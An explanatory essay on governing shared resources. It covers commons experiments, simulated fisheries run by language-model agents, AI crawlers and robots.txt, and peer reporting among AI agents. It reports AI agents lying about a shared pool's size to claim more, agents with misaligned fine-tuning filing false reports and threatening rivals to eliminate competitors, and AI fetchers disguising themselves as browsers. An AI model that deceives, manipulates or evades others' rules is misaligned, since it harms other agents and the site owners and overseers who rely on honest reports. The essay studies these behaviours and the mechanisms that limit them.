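*Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) tested what happens when one member has more power. The study put 280 students into 70 anonymous groups of four to play a single round. In 36 of the groups, the members shared a fund of $120. Each could take up to $30, but every $3 taken was worth only $1 to the taker. The four then split whatever remained equally. A person who took $3 therefore gained 25 cents, after losing 75 cents from their own share, and cost each of the other three 75 cents. The group earned $120 if nobody took anything and $40 if they emptied the fund.

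In some groups, all four chose at the same time. In others, three chose first and the fourth, a "boss", saw what they had taken before choosing under the same $30 limit. A "king" also chose last but could take everything that was left.

A king sharply reduced what the group earned from the common fund, while a boss made no significant difference. The first three players left an average of $13.41 each out of the $30 they could have taken, so the king found about $70 in the fund. Kings took about $48, $18 more than anyone else was allowed to take. The group ended up with about $55 in total. Knowing that a king would follow also led players to take more than players in equal groups did.

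The other 34 groups played a version with the same possible payoffs, in which each player started with $10 of their own and could contribute to a fund that tripled in value. Kings in this version took an average of only $0.63 from the others' contributions, although the others had been about as generous as in the common-fund version. Cox and colleagues attribute this to reciprocity, because a contribution from someone's own money looks more like a gift than money left in a common fund, which only looks like taking less. This suggests that a powerful member may show more restraint when weaker members own their shares from the start. But the players were strangers who met once and could not talk or retaliate, and a king who dealt with the others repeatedly might take less.

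### When unequal shares help

*Draining the Energy Commons* cites laboratory studies in which differences between participants increased overuse. Other research suggests that the effect depends on which advantages each participant has. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) had 203 pairs play an online game for at least 20 rounds. In each round, the two players received 100 tokens between them, and each chose how many to put into a joint fund. The experimenters multiplied each contribution by that player's productivity and split the fund equally. Each contributed token returned less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the pair.

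Cooperation can last in such a game only if each player's loss from the other's withdrawal, multiplied by the chance of another round, is at least as large as the gain from keeping everything. The table applies this condition to the more tempted player in each version of the game, and its last column shows what people did.

| Version of the game | Gain from keeping everything for one round | Loss per round if the other player stops | Rounds in which both gave everything |
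|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens each, productivity 1.6 each | 10 | 40 | 56.7% |
| 75 and 25 tokens, productivity 1.6 each | 15 | 20 | 28.6% |
| 50 tokens each, productivity 1.9 and 1.3 | 17.5 | 47.5 | 51.3% |
| More productive player has 75 tokens | 3.75 | 16.25 | 57.6% |
| More productive player has 25 tokens | 26.25 | 23.75 | 15.9% |

Both players gave everything more often when the gain from keeping tokens was smaller relative to the loss the other player could impose in return. In the last version, the richer player gained more by keeping the tokens than the poorer player could ever take away, so the poorer player had no effective threat. The two also seem to have disagreed about what was fair. In 12.4% of rounds, both players gave 25 tokens, which was everything the poorer player had but only a third of what the richer player had.

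Inequality helped when the more productive player had more tokens to contribute. Both players contributed all their tokens about as often as under full equality, but the pairs produced the largest surplus of any version because more of the tokens came from the more productive player. Even the player who earned less did about as well as players with equal tokens and unequal productivity. Hauser and colleagues also prove that cooperation becomes impossible once one player holds too many of the tokens, however productive each player is.

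By the same reasoning, a fishing community might give a larger quota to a member who runs the hatchery. That fits Ostrom's principle of proportion, though the community would have to know who does the most for the stock. It also matters that the richer player in this experiment still needed the poorer one's contributions, whereas a king can take what the others leave without needing anything more from them.

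### Moving the norm from equals to a king

GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, was the first well-known test of whether language-model agents can share a fishery. All its agents had equal rights. Only a small fraction of the models kept the stock alive, and the others failed mostly because they didn't think through the long-term effects of their catches. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) asked whether agents that succeed in sharing as equals can still do so when one has more power. Borah's simulation, SovSim, repeats Cox and colleagues' game for up to 12 rounds with AI agents in place of students.

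Four agents share a pool of 120. After each harvest the remainder doubles, up to a maximum of 120, and the pool collapses if less than 12 remains. The agents can therefore take 60 between them, or 15 each, without shrinking the pool. As in the original game, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains. If all four take 15, each earns 20 a round and 240 over the whole game. If all four take the limit of 30 at once, each earns 10 and the game is over. (They would earn even more by taking nothing, so 15 is a ceiling on sustainable harvests and not the best choice.)

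When agents have equal power, no single agent can destroy a healthy pool in one round. If one takes 30 while the other three keep to 15 each, the pool shrinks from 120 to 90, then to 30, and runs out in the third round. The others have two rounds to notice and cut back, and the greedy agent has time to see its future earnings fall.

A king removes that protection. If the other three limit themselves to 15 each, 75 remains, and the king can take all of it before anyone responds. Emptying the pool early still leaves the king worse off, because it earns 25 instead of 20 that round and then nothing. A king that planned ahead would wait until the last round. The king running on GPT-4o did so, taking about 15 a round and then about 75 in round 12, when it wrote in its reasoning that sustainability no longer mattered. Most kings did not wait. The one running on GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what the others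 had left, and its pool lasted one round.

The table shows the results for the six models in Borah's main comparison. The survival rate is the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds. The fall in survival rate is relative to each model's own rate when all members were equals, averaged over the six models.

| Fourth agent | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Average rounds survived | Average fall in survival rate |
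|---|---|---|---|
| An equal | 27 of 30 | 11.5 | – |
| Boss: moves last, same limit of 30 | 14 of 30 | 8.2 | 53.3% |
| King: moves last, no limit | 7 of 30 | 4.5 | 76.7% |
| King who also announces the size of the pool | 4 of 30 | 3.8 | 86.7% |

Across all eleven models that Borah tested, the falls were 34.5%, 72.7% and 87.3%. The choice of models therefore affected the damage done by a boss much more than the damage done by a king.

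The boss is harder to explain than the king, because an equal could also have taken 30. Moving last probably matters because a boss knows exactly how much the others have left, whereas an equal who overfishes risks doing so in the same round as someone else. Weaker agents then began overfishing too. With GPT-4o-mini, ordinary agents never took more than their sustainable share when all agents were equal, but did so in 59% of their decisions under a boss.

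Checking only whether the stock survives can also miss exploitation. GPT-5's boss took about 30 in every round, while its three workers took only about 9 each. Their total of 57 was just within the sustainable limit of 60, so the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

Kings who could announce the size of the pool misstated it in 108 of 115 rounds. They usually understated it, which encourages the others to take less. The lies did not significantly shorten the pool's life, but they gave the king a larger share of the pool. The monitoring that Ostrom's principles require is therefore of little use to weaker members if the strongest member does the counting. Monitoring by the members also depends on honesty. In another simulated fishery, in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents can file reports, and false reports would mislead the group.

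In separate tests, GPT-4o-mini identified a sustainable catch every time, and all six models usually recognised that a sustainable strategy would earn more over several rounds, so ignorance does not explain the collapses. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two of the models, their behaviour hardly changed, so the agents were not acting out the role of a king either.

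Each model played only five runs per condition, so the figures for any single model are rough, but the overall drop is far too large to be chance. All four agents in a run were copies of one model, so power clearly caused the change, but the runs don't show how a cautious model would fare under a bold one. The agents also could not talk to or punish each other. Most of the models are now old, and two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash, kept the pool from collapsing in every run with an ordinary king.

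The simplest fix is to cap the king's catch, which turns the king into a boss. Pools under a boss outlasted those under a king in 22 of 30 matched pairs of runs, and the reverse happened once. Borah compares the cap to Ostrom's graduated sanctions, but sanctions penalize overfishing, while the cap in SovSim prevents the boss from catching more than 30. In a real fishery, somebody would have to impose the cap on the most powerful member, who would have good reason to resist.

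### Returning the catch or expelling the offender

An agent can also gain power by ignoring a norm that everyone else follows. *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, added one greedy outsider to a simulated fishery in which language models normally cooperated. The stock fell to zero within two or three rounds, and social pressure did not prevent it. When the agents could instead vote by majority to return an offender's catch to the pool immediately, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch after a delay worked less well.

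SovSim's numbers suggest why. Suppose three agents take 15 each and an outsider takes 60, which leaves 15 in the pool.

- If the group returns the 60 at once, 75 remains and the pool regrows to 120.
- If the group returns it a round later, the 15 has doubled to 30, and the pool then stands at 90.
- If the group expels the outsider, who keeps the catch, the pool stands at 30. The other three would have to take nothing for two rounds to bring it back to 120.

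Expulsion prevents the next offence but does not repair the damage already done, which grows over time in a resource that regrows from what is left. It is also a weak threat to an outsider who never planned to stay.

Graduated sanctions that begin with a warning and then a small fine suit a neighbour who takes a little too much, since the stock can survive while the neighbour reconsiders. They are too slow for an agent that can empty the lake in two rounds. A group could reverse every excess catch immediately but increase the penalty only for repeat offenders, so someone who overfished by mistake would lose only the excess.

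Restitution also has weaknesses. Offenders who lose only their excess catch, and only when caught, still gain on average from overfishing, so a further penalty is necessary wherever detection is imperfect. A majority could also vote to confiscate an honest member's catch. At sea, the fish are dead by the time anyone votes, so they can't be returned to the stock. The nearest substitute is to deduct the excess from the offender's next quota, but this delays restitution, and delayed restitution did worse than immediate restitution. Immediate return is easier for some resources that AI agents share, such as unspent computing credits.

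Two models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. Conversation takes less effort than a vote, but it works only if the outsider responds to persuasion, whereas a vote that physically returns the catch doesn't depend on the outsider's attitude.

### Altruists and selfish agents under one vote

Members of a fishery may have equal power and still want different things. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated fishing groups that were all altruistic, all selfish or half of each. Every agent had to eat a fixed amount each round. Agents could give up some of their own resources to punish others, could learn from more successful neighbours, and voted each round on a shared harvesting norm. A run ended when the stock ran out or the first agent starved, so a group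 could fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

Gupta and colleagues first used agents that followed fixed formulas. When they switched punishment off after 15 rounds, the stock collapsed sooner. Altruistic groups lasted longest where fish bred slowly. Where fish bred quickly, mixed groups did best because their variety helped them find a good harvest level, while altruists sometimes starved even though the lake was well stocked.

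Language models did not consistently show this benefit of mixing. They tended to stay close to the norm they started with instead of copying successful neighbours outright. Three larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, did better when they started out altruistic and fish bred slowly, while runs with smaller models collapsed early whatever the models' starting attitude.

Voting mattered more than imitation. Groups with neither lasted an average of 16.2 rounds out of a possible 50, and groups that could only learn from one another's success lasted 17.6. Groups that could only vote lasted 27.1 rounds, and the initially selfish ones among them lasted 38.2. Selfish groups sometimes did better with voting alone than with both, perhaps because the neighbour who does best in the short run is often overfishing. Voting helped GPT-4o less, and its groups lasted only 16.7 rounds with it.

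These votes took place among agents with equal power, and the winning norm was a sentence that the agents interpreted and enforced themselves, so a more powerful member could ignore it. Such a member could also ignore the argument that improved cooperation in GovSim, which told agents what would happen if everyone fished more than a certain amount. That argument suits a group of equals because each of them can imagine the others doing the same, but a member who alone has the power to overfish knows that the others can't.

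### Norms that favour the worst-off

An equal quota can be unfair even when everyone obeys it, because some members need more fish or can reach fewer. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging unequal arrangements by how well they serve the people who benefit least. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) builds this principle, called maximin, into agents that learn by trial and error.

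Four agents foraged for berries to stay alive. In one setting, only tall agents could see the berries in trees and only short agents could see those on the ground. In another, each agent had its own allotment, and some allotments produced more than others. Agents could eat their berries or throw them to one another. After each action, an agent built on maximin received a bonus of 0.4 if the worst-off agent's position had improved, and a penalty of 0.4 if it had passed up a chance to improve that position. To keep the comparison fair, Woodgate and colleagues gave these agents smaller rewards for finding and eating berries than ordinary agents received.

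The worst-off agent fared better under the norms that emerged among maximin agents than under those that emerged among ordinary agents, even though the ordinary agents also earned a reward for throwing berries to others. The maximin groups also shared more equally, did better in total and survived longer. Helping the weakest did not hurt the group here, partly because an agent that starves can no longer pick the berries that only it can see.

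The method needs a reliable measure of who is worst off. In the simulation, every agent could see how many days each of the others could survive on its health and berries. If agents reported their own survival time, a well-fed agent could claim to be starving, much as strong agents claimed to be weak under self-declared tiers. The maximin agents also had a built-in reason to care about the weakest. A king built by someone else might not, so a fishery with such a king would still need to cap its catch, and could use the worst-off member's needs to help set the cap.

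## Robots.txt: a voluntary rule for web crawlers of every kind

Visitors to a website share its capacity, and one that uses too much can slow the site for everyone. Many visitors are crawlers, programs that download pages automatically. A site's owner can use a text file named robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages, but the file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it.

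### A request without a lock

A short file might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /search/
```

The owner uses the first group of lines to ask any crawler without a group of its own to stay out of the drafts folder. The owner uses the second to ask GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI, to stay off the whole site, and the third to ask Googlebot, Google's search crawler, to avoid only the site's own search pages. Googlebot may still read the drafts, because a crawler with its own group doesn't have to follow the general one.

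Martijn Koster came up with robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his website. Search engines adopted the file, and it served as an informal standard for more than 20 years, according to Illyes's *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a formal version, *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. *RFC 9309* specifies exactly how a crawler must read the file, but adds that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". It tells site owners to protect private pages by other means, such as passwords, because anyone can read the file and see which folders the owner would rather hide.

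The standard can put crawlers that obey it at a disadvantage. If a server fault prevents a crawler from reading the file, the crawler must at first treat the whole site as closed, while a crawler that never looks for the file can keep crawling.

Enforcement mattered little while crawling benefited both sides. Search engines needed sites to let them in, and they sent visitors in return. AI services send fewer. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. Operators also choose the names their crawlers give, so an operator that wants to ignore robots.txt can use another name and expect almost no penalty.

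### Crawlers with different objectives

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites in late summer 2025. The last column of the table gives the share of these sites that banned each crawler completely.

| Kind of visitor | Example | What its operator wants | Sites that ban it |
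|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Googlebot | An index that leads people to pages | 4.0% |
| AI search engine | PerplexityBot | Pages to use in AI answers | 6.0% |
| Agent fetching for a user | ChatGPT-User | A page that answers one person's question | 6.5% |
| Open archive | CCBot, from Common Crawl | A public copy of part of the web | 9.5% |
| AI training crawler | GPTBot | Text for training models | 10.6% |

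Academic researchers crawl too, often with small programs that no site owner has heard of. Site owners ban Common Crawl, a web archive, almost as often as GPTBot, probably because AI developers rely on it. Datasets derived from Common Crawl supplied over 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and Llama.

Companies disagree about whether an agent that fetches a page for a user is a crawler. OpenAI says that a person starts each ChatGPT-User request, so "robots.txt rules may not apply". Anthropic says that its bots follow the file, and makes no exception for user-started requests. RFC 9309 doesn't settle the matter. It defines crawlers as automated clients and mentions browsers as programs that display pages, but doesn't discuss software that reads a page for a user.

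OpenAI's position has some force, because a person can open a page in a browser without consulting robots.txt, and an assistant that opens it for someone who can't see the screen is doing much the same job. But Chen and colleagues found that some services keep the pages they fetch and reuse them for other customers, which browsers don't do. They had a service fetch a page for one customer, then used another account to ask it about a different part of the page. The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered correctly without fetching the page again. An agent that discarded each page after answering would have a better claim to be treated like a browser.

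### What crawlers do when the rules tighten

The largest controlled test of compliance comes from Duke University. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) collected 40 days of traffic from 36 university websites, including visits from 130 bots that identified themselves. They also changed the robots.txt file on one busy site every two weeks. They started with almost no restrictions, then asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, then to read only one section of the site, and finally to read nothing. At the university's request, they exempted eight crawlers, most of them run by search engines, from the last two rules.

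Average compliance was 62% with the delay, 31% with the limit to one section and 26% with the full ban. Compliance with the delay is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two rules, it is the share of requests that went to permitted pages or robots.txt.

| Bot | Operator | 30-second delay | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticScholarBot | Allen Institute for AI | 66% | 100% | 100% |
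| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| BrightEdge | BrightEdge | 100% | 28% | 0% |
| Headless Chrome | Various | 4% | 28% | 1% |

Many scrapers use Headless Chrome, a browser that runs without a screen. Bytespider's score is unsurprising because ByteDance had not promised to obey robots.txt. In an earlier, smaller test in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), Bytespider fetched the file and ignored it, while seven crawlers from companies such as OpenAI, Amazon and Meta obeyed it.

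Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. This is partly because bots that already visit slowly satisfy a crawl delay without changing their behavior, whereas obeying a ban would require them to stop crawling. BrightEdge's crawler scored 100% on the delay although it never fetched robots.txt during the experiment. Some other bots may have been slow to detect changes to the file. Under RFC 9309, crawlers should not rely on a copy for more than 24 hours, but fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week.

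A crawler that has obeyed robots.txt can also stop checking it without warning. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User obeyed the full ban in early 2025, but when Chen and colleagues tested it between September and November 2026, it never requested the file. Anthropic's equivalent had checked the file within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. The test sites allowed every crawler, so ChatGPT-User broke no ban there, but it couldn't have detected one without requesting the file.

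In a follow-up study, *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026), members of the Duke group tested what chatbots say after a site tells crawlers to stay out. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave each visiting crawler a different version. One crawler might get a page where Alice came from New York, and another a page where she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later mentioned Los Angeles, the researchers knew which crawler had supplied the page.

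The researchers got usable answers from 18 chatbots. They then took ten of the sites offline and banned all crawlers from the other ten. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the chatbots still returned content from both groups, and only Duck.ai stopped returning content from both. This shows that a ban works poorly for withdrawing a page. It doesn't prove that anyone broke a ban, because the crawlers had copied the pages before the bans began. Ten of the chatbots also repeated versions of pages that the researchers had served only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. A site owner who wanted to keep pages out of those chatbots might have to keep them out of those search engines too.

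### How the bans spread

Bans on GPTBot spread after OpenAI announced in the summer of 2023 that it would obey robots.txt. The share of reputable news sites that banned at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025). Bans are more common among popular sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the thousand most popular sites fully banned GPTBot, compared with 10.6% of the top million.

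Many site owners have no policy aimed at AI crawlers. Only 55.6% of the top million sites had a robots.txt file, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 64.1% of the files they collected contained only rules that applied to all crawlers. Some of these owners presumably want AI services to find them, and others may not know which bots to ban. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out that an owner who hasn't heard of a bot can keep it out only by banning all bots.

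The bans also change what crawlers that follow robots.txt collect. Of the news outlets that raters judged highly factual, 55% banned GPTBot, compared with 4% of those rated low for factuality. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a cleaned-up dataset drawn from Common Crawl, and found that the share of text from highly factual news sources had fallen from 0.46% to 0.26%. They found no decline in the educational quality of the text overall, so the harm so far seems concentrated in news.

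### Who gets in and who stays out

The best-known accusation of evasion is against Perplexity, an AI search company. In August 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, reported that it had set up new sites and banned all crawlers from them, but that Perplexity still gave detailed answers about their contents. Cloudflare also said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, a program posing as an ordinary Chrome browser sent requests from changing addresses.

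Perplexity called Cloudflare's report a sales pitch and said that it had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. It also argued that fetching a page at a user's request is not crawling. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it had something to gain from the accusation. Kim and colleagues, who had no such interest, found that Perplexity's declared crawler behaved much the same whether or not robots.txt banned it completely. This is evidence that the crawler disregarded the file, but not that Perplexity disguised its crawling.

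The evidence of disguise is stronger for xAI. In Chen and colleagues' tests, its fetcher identified itself as an ordinary Mac browser and sent a median of six requests per question. The requests came from more than a thousand networks. Only 38 of 100 sampled requests came from hosting companies, so blocking data centres would have missed most of them. xAI does not document whether its fetcher follows robots.txt. The test sites had no ban for the fetcher to evade, but an owner who wanted to ban it elsewhere could not have named it in robots.txt.

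In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the full ban shut out SemanticScholarBot, which works for a free academic search engine run by a non-profit institute. It requested only robots.txt, while Headless Chrome kept reading other pages and the exemptions let Google and Bing in. The university had exempted the crawlers it knew it wanted, so a less familiar one that obeyed the rules lost access, even though the university had not meant to exclude Semantic Scholar in particular.

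Sites also exclude archives deliberately. In August 2025 Reddit said it would limit the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which preserves old versions of web pages, to Reddit's home page. Reddit said AI companies had been taking its content from the archive to get round its restrictions. It did not accuse the archive of training models. The archive's director said the two organisations were still in talks. Reddit's concern was reasonable, but historians lost a record of its discussions because of how others used the copies.

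AI companies can pay for access to some sites that would otherwise block their crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that newspapers including *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements while banning those of other AI companies. A small developer or university that cannot pay for a licence gets only the content that its rivals can also take for free.

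### Preferences about use

Robots.txt covers which pages a crawler may fetch, not what its operator does with them afterwards. A site owner who wants to allow archiving but not AI training has to guess each crawler's purpose from its name. *terms.txt* (2026) describes how a small site may therefore have to choose between accepting training and becoming harder to find.

The IETF has been working since early 2025 on a common way for site owners to state preferences about how their content is used. Its drafts treat training, AI answers and search as separate uses, but they were still unfinished in October 2026, according to the Japanese blog AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026). Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposes a simpler approach that keeps the existing robots.txt format. The owner writes an ordinary group of rules but addresses it to a purpose, such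 as training, rather than to a named crawler.

Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for Kelley's proposal in late October 2026. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, warns that the announcements did not explain how the proposal relates to the unfinished IETF standard. Following the signal is voluntary, and OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to implement it "in the coming months".

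This is the easiest fix for a small site, since a few lines would replace a growing list of names, but it has drawbacks. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that sites using Microsoft's older opt-outs must switch by 1 March 2027. Google will also apply the signal to grounding, the use of web pages to support Gemini's answers, so a site that refuses training may become less visible there.

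Honest archives could benefit most, because an owner could refuse to have pages used for training but still allow them to be preserved. But a website cannot see what happens to a page after a crawler fetches it, and an archive cannot easily control what people do with its copies. Seiden and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to carry an owner's preferences from the website to the archive and on to the people who use its copies.

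### Proof of identity

Under robots.txt, a crawler declares its own class, as agents did under self-declared tiers, so a program can call itself Googlebot to get the access a site gives Google. Kim and colleagues flagged 33 of 9,103 requests labelled Googlebot as probable fakes because they came from unexpected networks. The university's own filters had probably removed other fakes.

A cryptographic signature makes this kind of lie much harder. The crawler's operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key. The website checks the signature against the public key, and an impostor who copies the crawler's name cannot produce a valid signature. Cloudflare has such a system, called Web Bot Auth, and the IETF is working on a common method. Chen and colleagues argue that a website must verify agents' identities before it can enforce any rule on them.

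A signature proves who sent a request but not what the sender will do with the page. It also helps only with crawlers that benefit from identifying themselves. Googlebot will sign its requests because websites want it to visit. A scraper that expects to be banned will leave its requests unsigned and imitate a person's browser, so a site that wants to stop it has to check its human visitors too.

Few small sites can do that themselves, so they depend on a large network. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that one such network already blocks bots it classifies as agents by default on pages with advertisements, if the domain is new to the network. A small researcher can create a key for almost nothing, but getting a network to recognise it is harder, because the network can verify an unknown student's signature and still not know who the student is.

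### Payment for access

Cloudflare began testing a system called pay per crawl in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the server can return a price instead, and the crawler can repeat the request with an agreement to pay. Unlike robots.txt, this system withholds the page until the crawler accepts the terms, if the server recognises it as a crawler.

A flat price per page is a much heavier burden for some operators than for others. At a hypothetical price of one cent a page, a research project that needs a million pages would have to pay $10,000, which a large AI company would hardly notice. A small site with 5,000 paid fetches a month would earn $50. That might be less than its content is worth, because a service can pay for a page once, keep a copy and use it to answer many users. If 100 people asked about the same page before the copy expired, the site would still receive one cent.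 A site owner can give chosen researchers free access, but only if the owner knows about them.

### What courts have decided

*Putting GenAI on Notice* describes ignoring robots.txt as "not clearly illegal". *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) considers whether an operator that ignores the file might be liable under contract, copyright or tort law. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unlawfully circumvented a technical protection by disregarding robots.txt. The judge compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which does not control access to a lawn. The ruling left open whether copying the pages infringed copyright.

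European law gives robots.txt more weight. Under a 2019 directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right, and for online content the reservation should be machine-readable. A robots.txt file may be enough, but owners have to draft it carefully. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that Dutch publishers could not rely on their files against a news-monitoring service, because the files named only certain AI bots and not the service's. Small publishers that copy a list of well-known bots could lose in the same way, and few of them can afford to litigate.

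Under the directive, research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, unlike others, may copy works for scientific research even if the owner objects. Robots.txt cannot express this distinction. In 2024, a Hamburg court applied the research exception to LAION, a non-profit that had compiled a large set of image links and descriptions for training AI. But a website does not have to send a page just because an archive may legally copy it, so the archive can still be refused if it fails a signature check or cannot pay.

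## Peer reporting among AI agents: when violators use the enforcement system

Agents that share a platform can see much of what the others do, so the operator can ask them to report violations. A website, by contrast, usually has to catch rule-breaking crawlers itself. Peer reporting saves the operator from watching every agent, but it also gives each agent a way to harm its competitors.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt tested how AI agents use peer reporting in a simulated fishery and two other competitions, each with its own written norms.

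| Simulation | What an agent does each round | How it scores | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Posts an advert for its product | One point for each of 64 simulated users who likes its post best | Meta's advertising rules |
| Chatbots | Answers the same request as one opponent | One point if more of five simulated users prefer its answer | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishing | Catches up to 100 fish from a shared lake | One point per fish | A United Nations code for fisheries |

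Ye and Steinhardt ran each setting with eight random seeds, for up to 15 rounds per run. The marketing and chatbot runs had 16 to 64 agents, and the fishing runs had 4 to 20. An agent could report any other agent and give a reason. An agent that the platform removed scored nothing from then on. The remaining agents could see which agents had been removed but not who had reported them.

Half the agents in each run were built to comply and half were not. Some of the non-compliant agents had extra training (fine-tuning) on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Their compliant counterparts had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. Other non-compliant agents had no extra training but received one of three prompts. The mildest was an instruction to win at all costs, the next was a hint that they could use the enforcement system to eliminate rivals, and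 the last was an explicit instruction to do so.

A language model later judged which agents had broken the norms. An agent with one or more violations counted as a violator, and a report counted as false if the judge had not flagged its target. A stronger judge found more violators, and the study's judge missed between a fifth and a quarter of them, so some of the reports counted as false were probably accurate.

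### False reports against competitors

At first the platform removed every reported agent without checking the report. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the agents with bad training filed a far larger share of false reports than the other agents did. The platform removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators.

Nobody had trained these agents to misuse reports. Ye and Steinhardt connect the behaviour to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad conduct also behaves badly in unrelated tasks. Some agents wrote down their motive, including one that reported the seller of a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few also threatened rivals in private messages or asked other agents to report someone. False reports became more common when the number of bad training examples grew from 10,000 to 20,000, and the same pattern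 appeared with a different base model. Agents told only to win at all costs lied less in these two simulations, and reached similar levels only when given a hint about eliminating rivals.

In early trials the chatbot agents rarely thought about reporting, so Ye and Steinhardt told all of them, compliant or not, to consider how to improve their ranking and whether their last opponent had broken a norm. Giving these instructions together may have suggested to the agents that reporting could improve their ranking. The marketing agents had no such instruction about ranking, so their false reports are better evidence that the behaviour arises unprompted.

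In the fishery, agents with the same bad training mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by self-interest. A marketing agent gains votes when any competitor is removed, honest or not, whereas a fisher gains most from removing whoever is emptying the lake. This can't be the whole explanation, since removing a careful fisher also leaves more fish for the rest. Better information could also explain the fishers' accuracy, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of self-interest. Fishers saw everyone's catch, while marketing agents saw only the most popular posts and chatbot agents saw only their last opponent's answer.

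Fishers told to win at all costs behaved quite differently and accused others indiscriminately. Their reports removed most of the population within three rounds.

### Five ways to act on a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- Naive removes every reported agent.
- Checked asks a small language model, the verifier, to compare the reported agent's recent actions with the norms. The platform removes the agent only if the verifier finds a clear violation.
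- Backfire works like Checked, but removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
- RepVote gives each agent a reliability score. A report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the target, and the verifier looks at the case only when that total reaches a threshold.
- EscRepVote works like RepVote, but takes more off the score for each additional false report.

Under Checked, a liar whose report fails can file another in the next round. Backfire stops that, but it punishes an honest mistake as heavily as a lie. RepVote and EscRepVote reduce the liar's influence but never remove an agent for a false report, so other agents have to report the liar's own violations to get it removed.

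The reliability score is

score = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + penalty),

where *v* is the number of the agent's reports that the verifier has confirmed. Under RepVote, the penalty is *f*, the number it has rejected. Under EscRepVote, it is 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*), so the first rejected report adds 3, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. A new agent starts at 2/3. The threshold for a check is also 2/3, so a newcomer can trigger one alone.

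The table shows the score of an agent with no confirmed reports, and how many it would need to climb back to 2/3.

| Rejected reports | RepVote score | Confirmed reports needed | EscRepVote score | Confirmed reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 8 | 0.06 | 60 |

If an honest agent misreads an advert and reports it wrongly, EscRepVote lowers its score to 2/(3 + 3), or 1/3. Its next report can't trigger a check alone, but it can if another agent with the same score reports the same target. After six confirmed reports, its score is 8/12, equal to its starting score. An agent with three rejected reports has a score of 2/21, and it would take seven reports from agents with that score to trigger one check.

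A liar can also protect its score by mixing in accurate reports. By Ye and Steinhardt's formulas, an agent that files 300 reports and wants to keep its score at 2/3 or above throughout can include 100 false ones under RepVote. A fixed penalty of 3 for each false report would cut that to 42, and EscRepVote cuts it to 9. Ye and Steinhardt also prove that, under EscRepVote, the score of an agent that lies at any constant rate eventually approaches zero.

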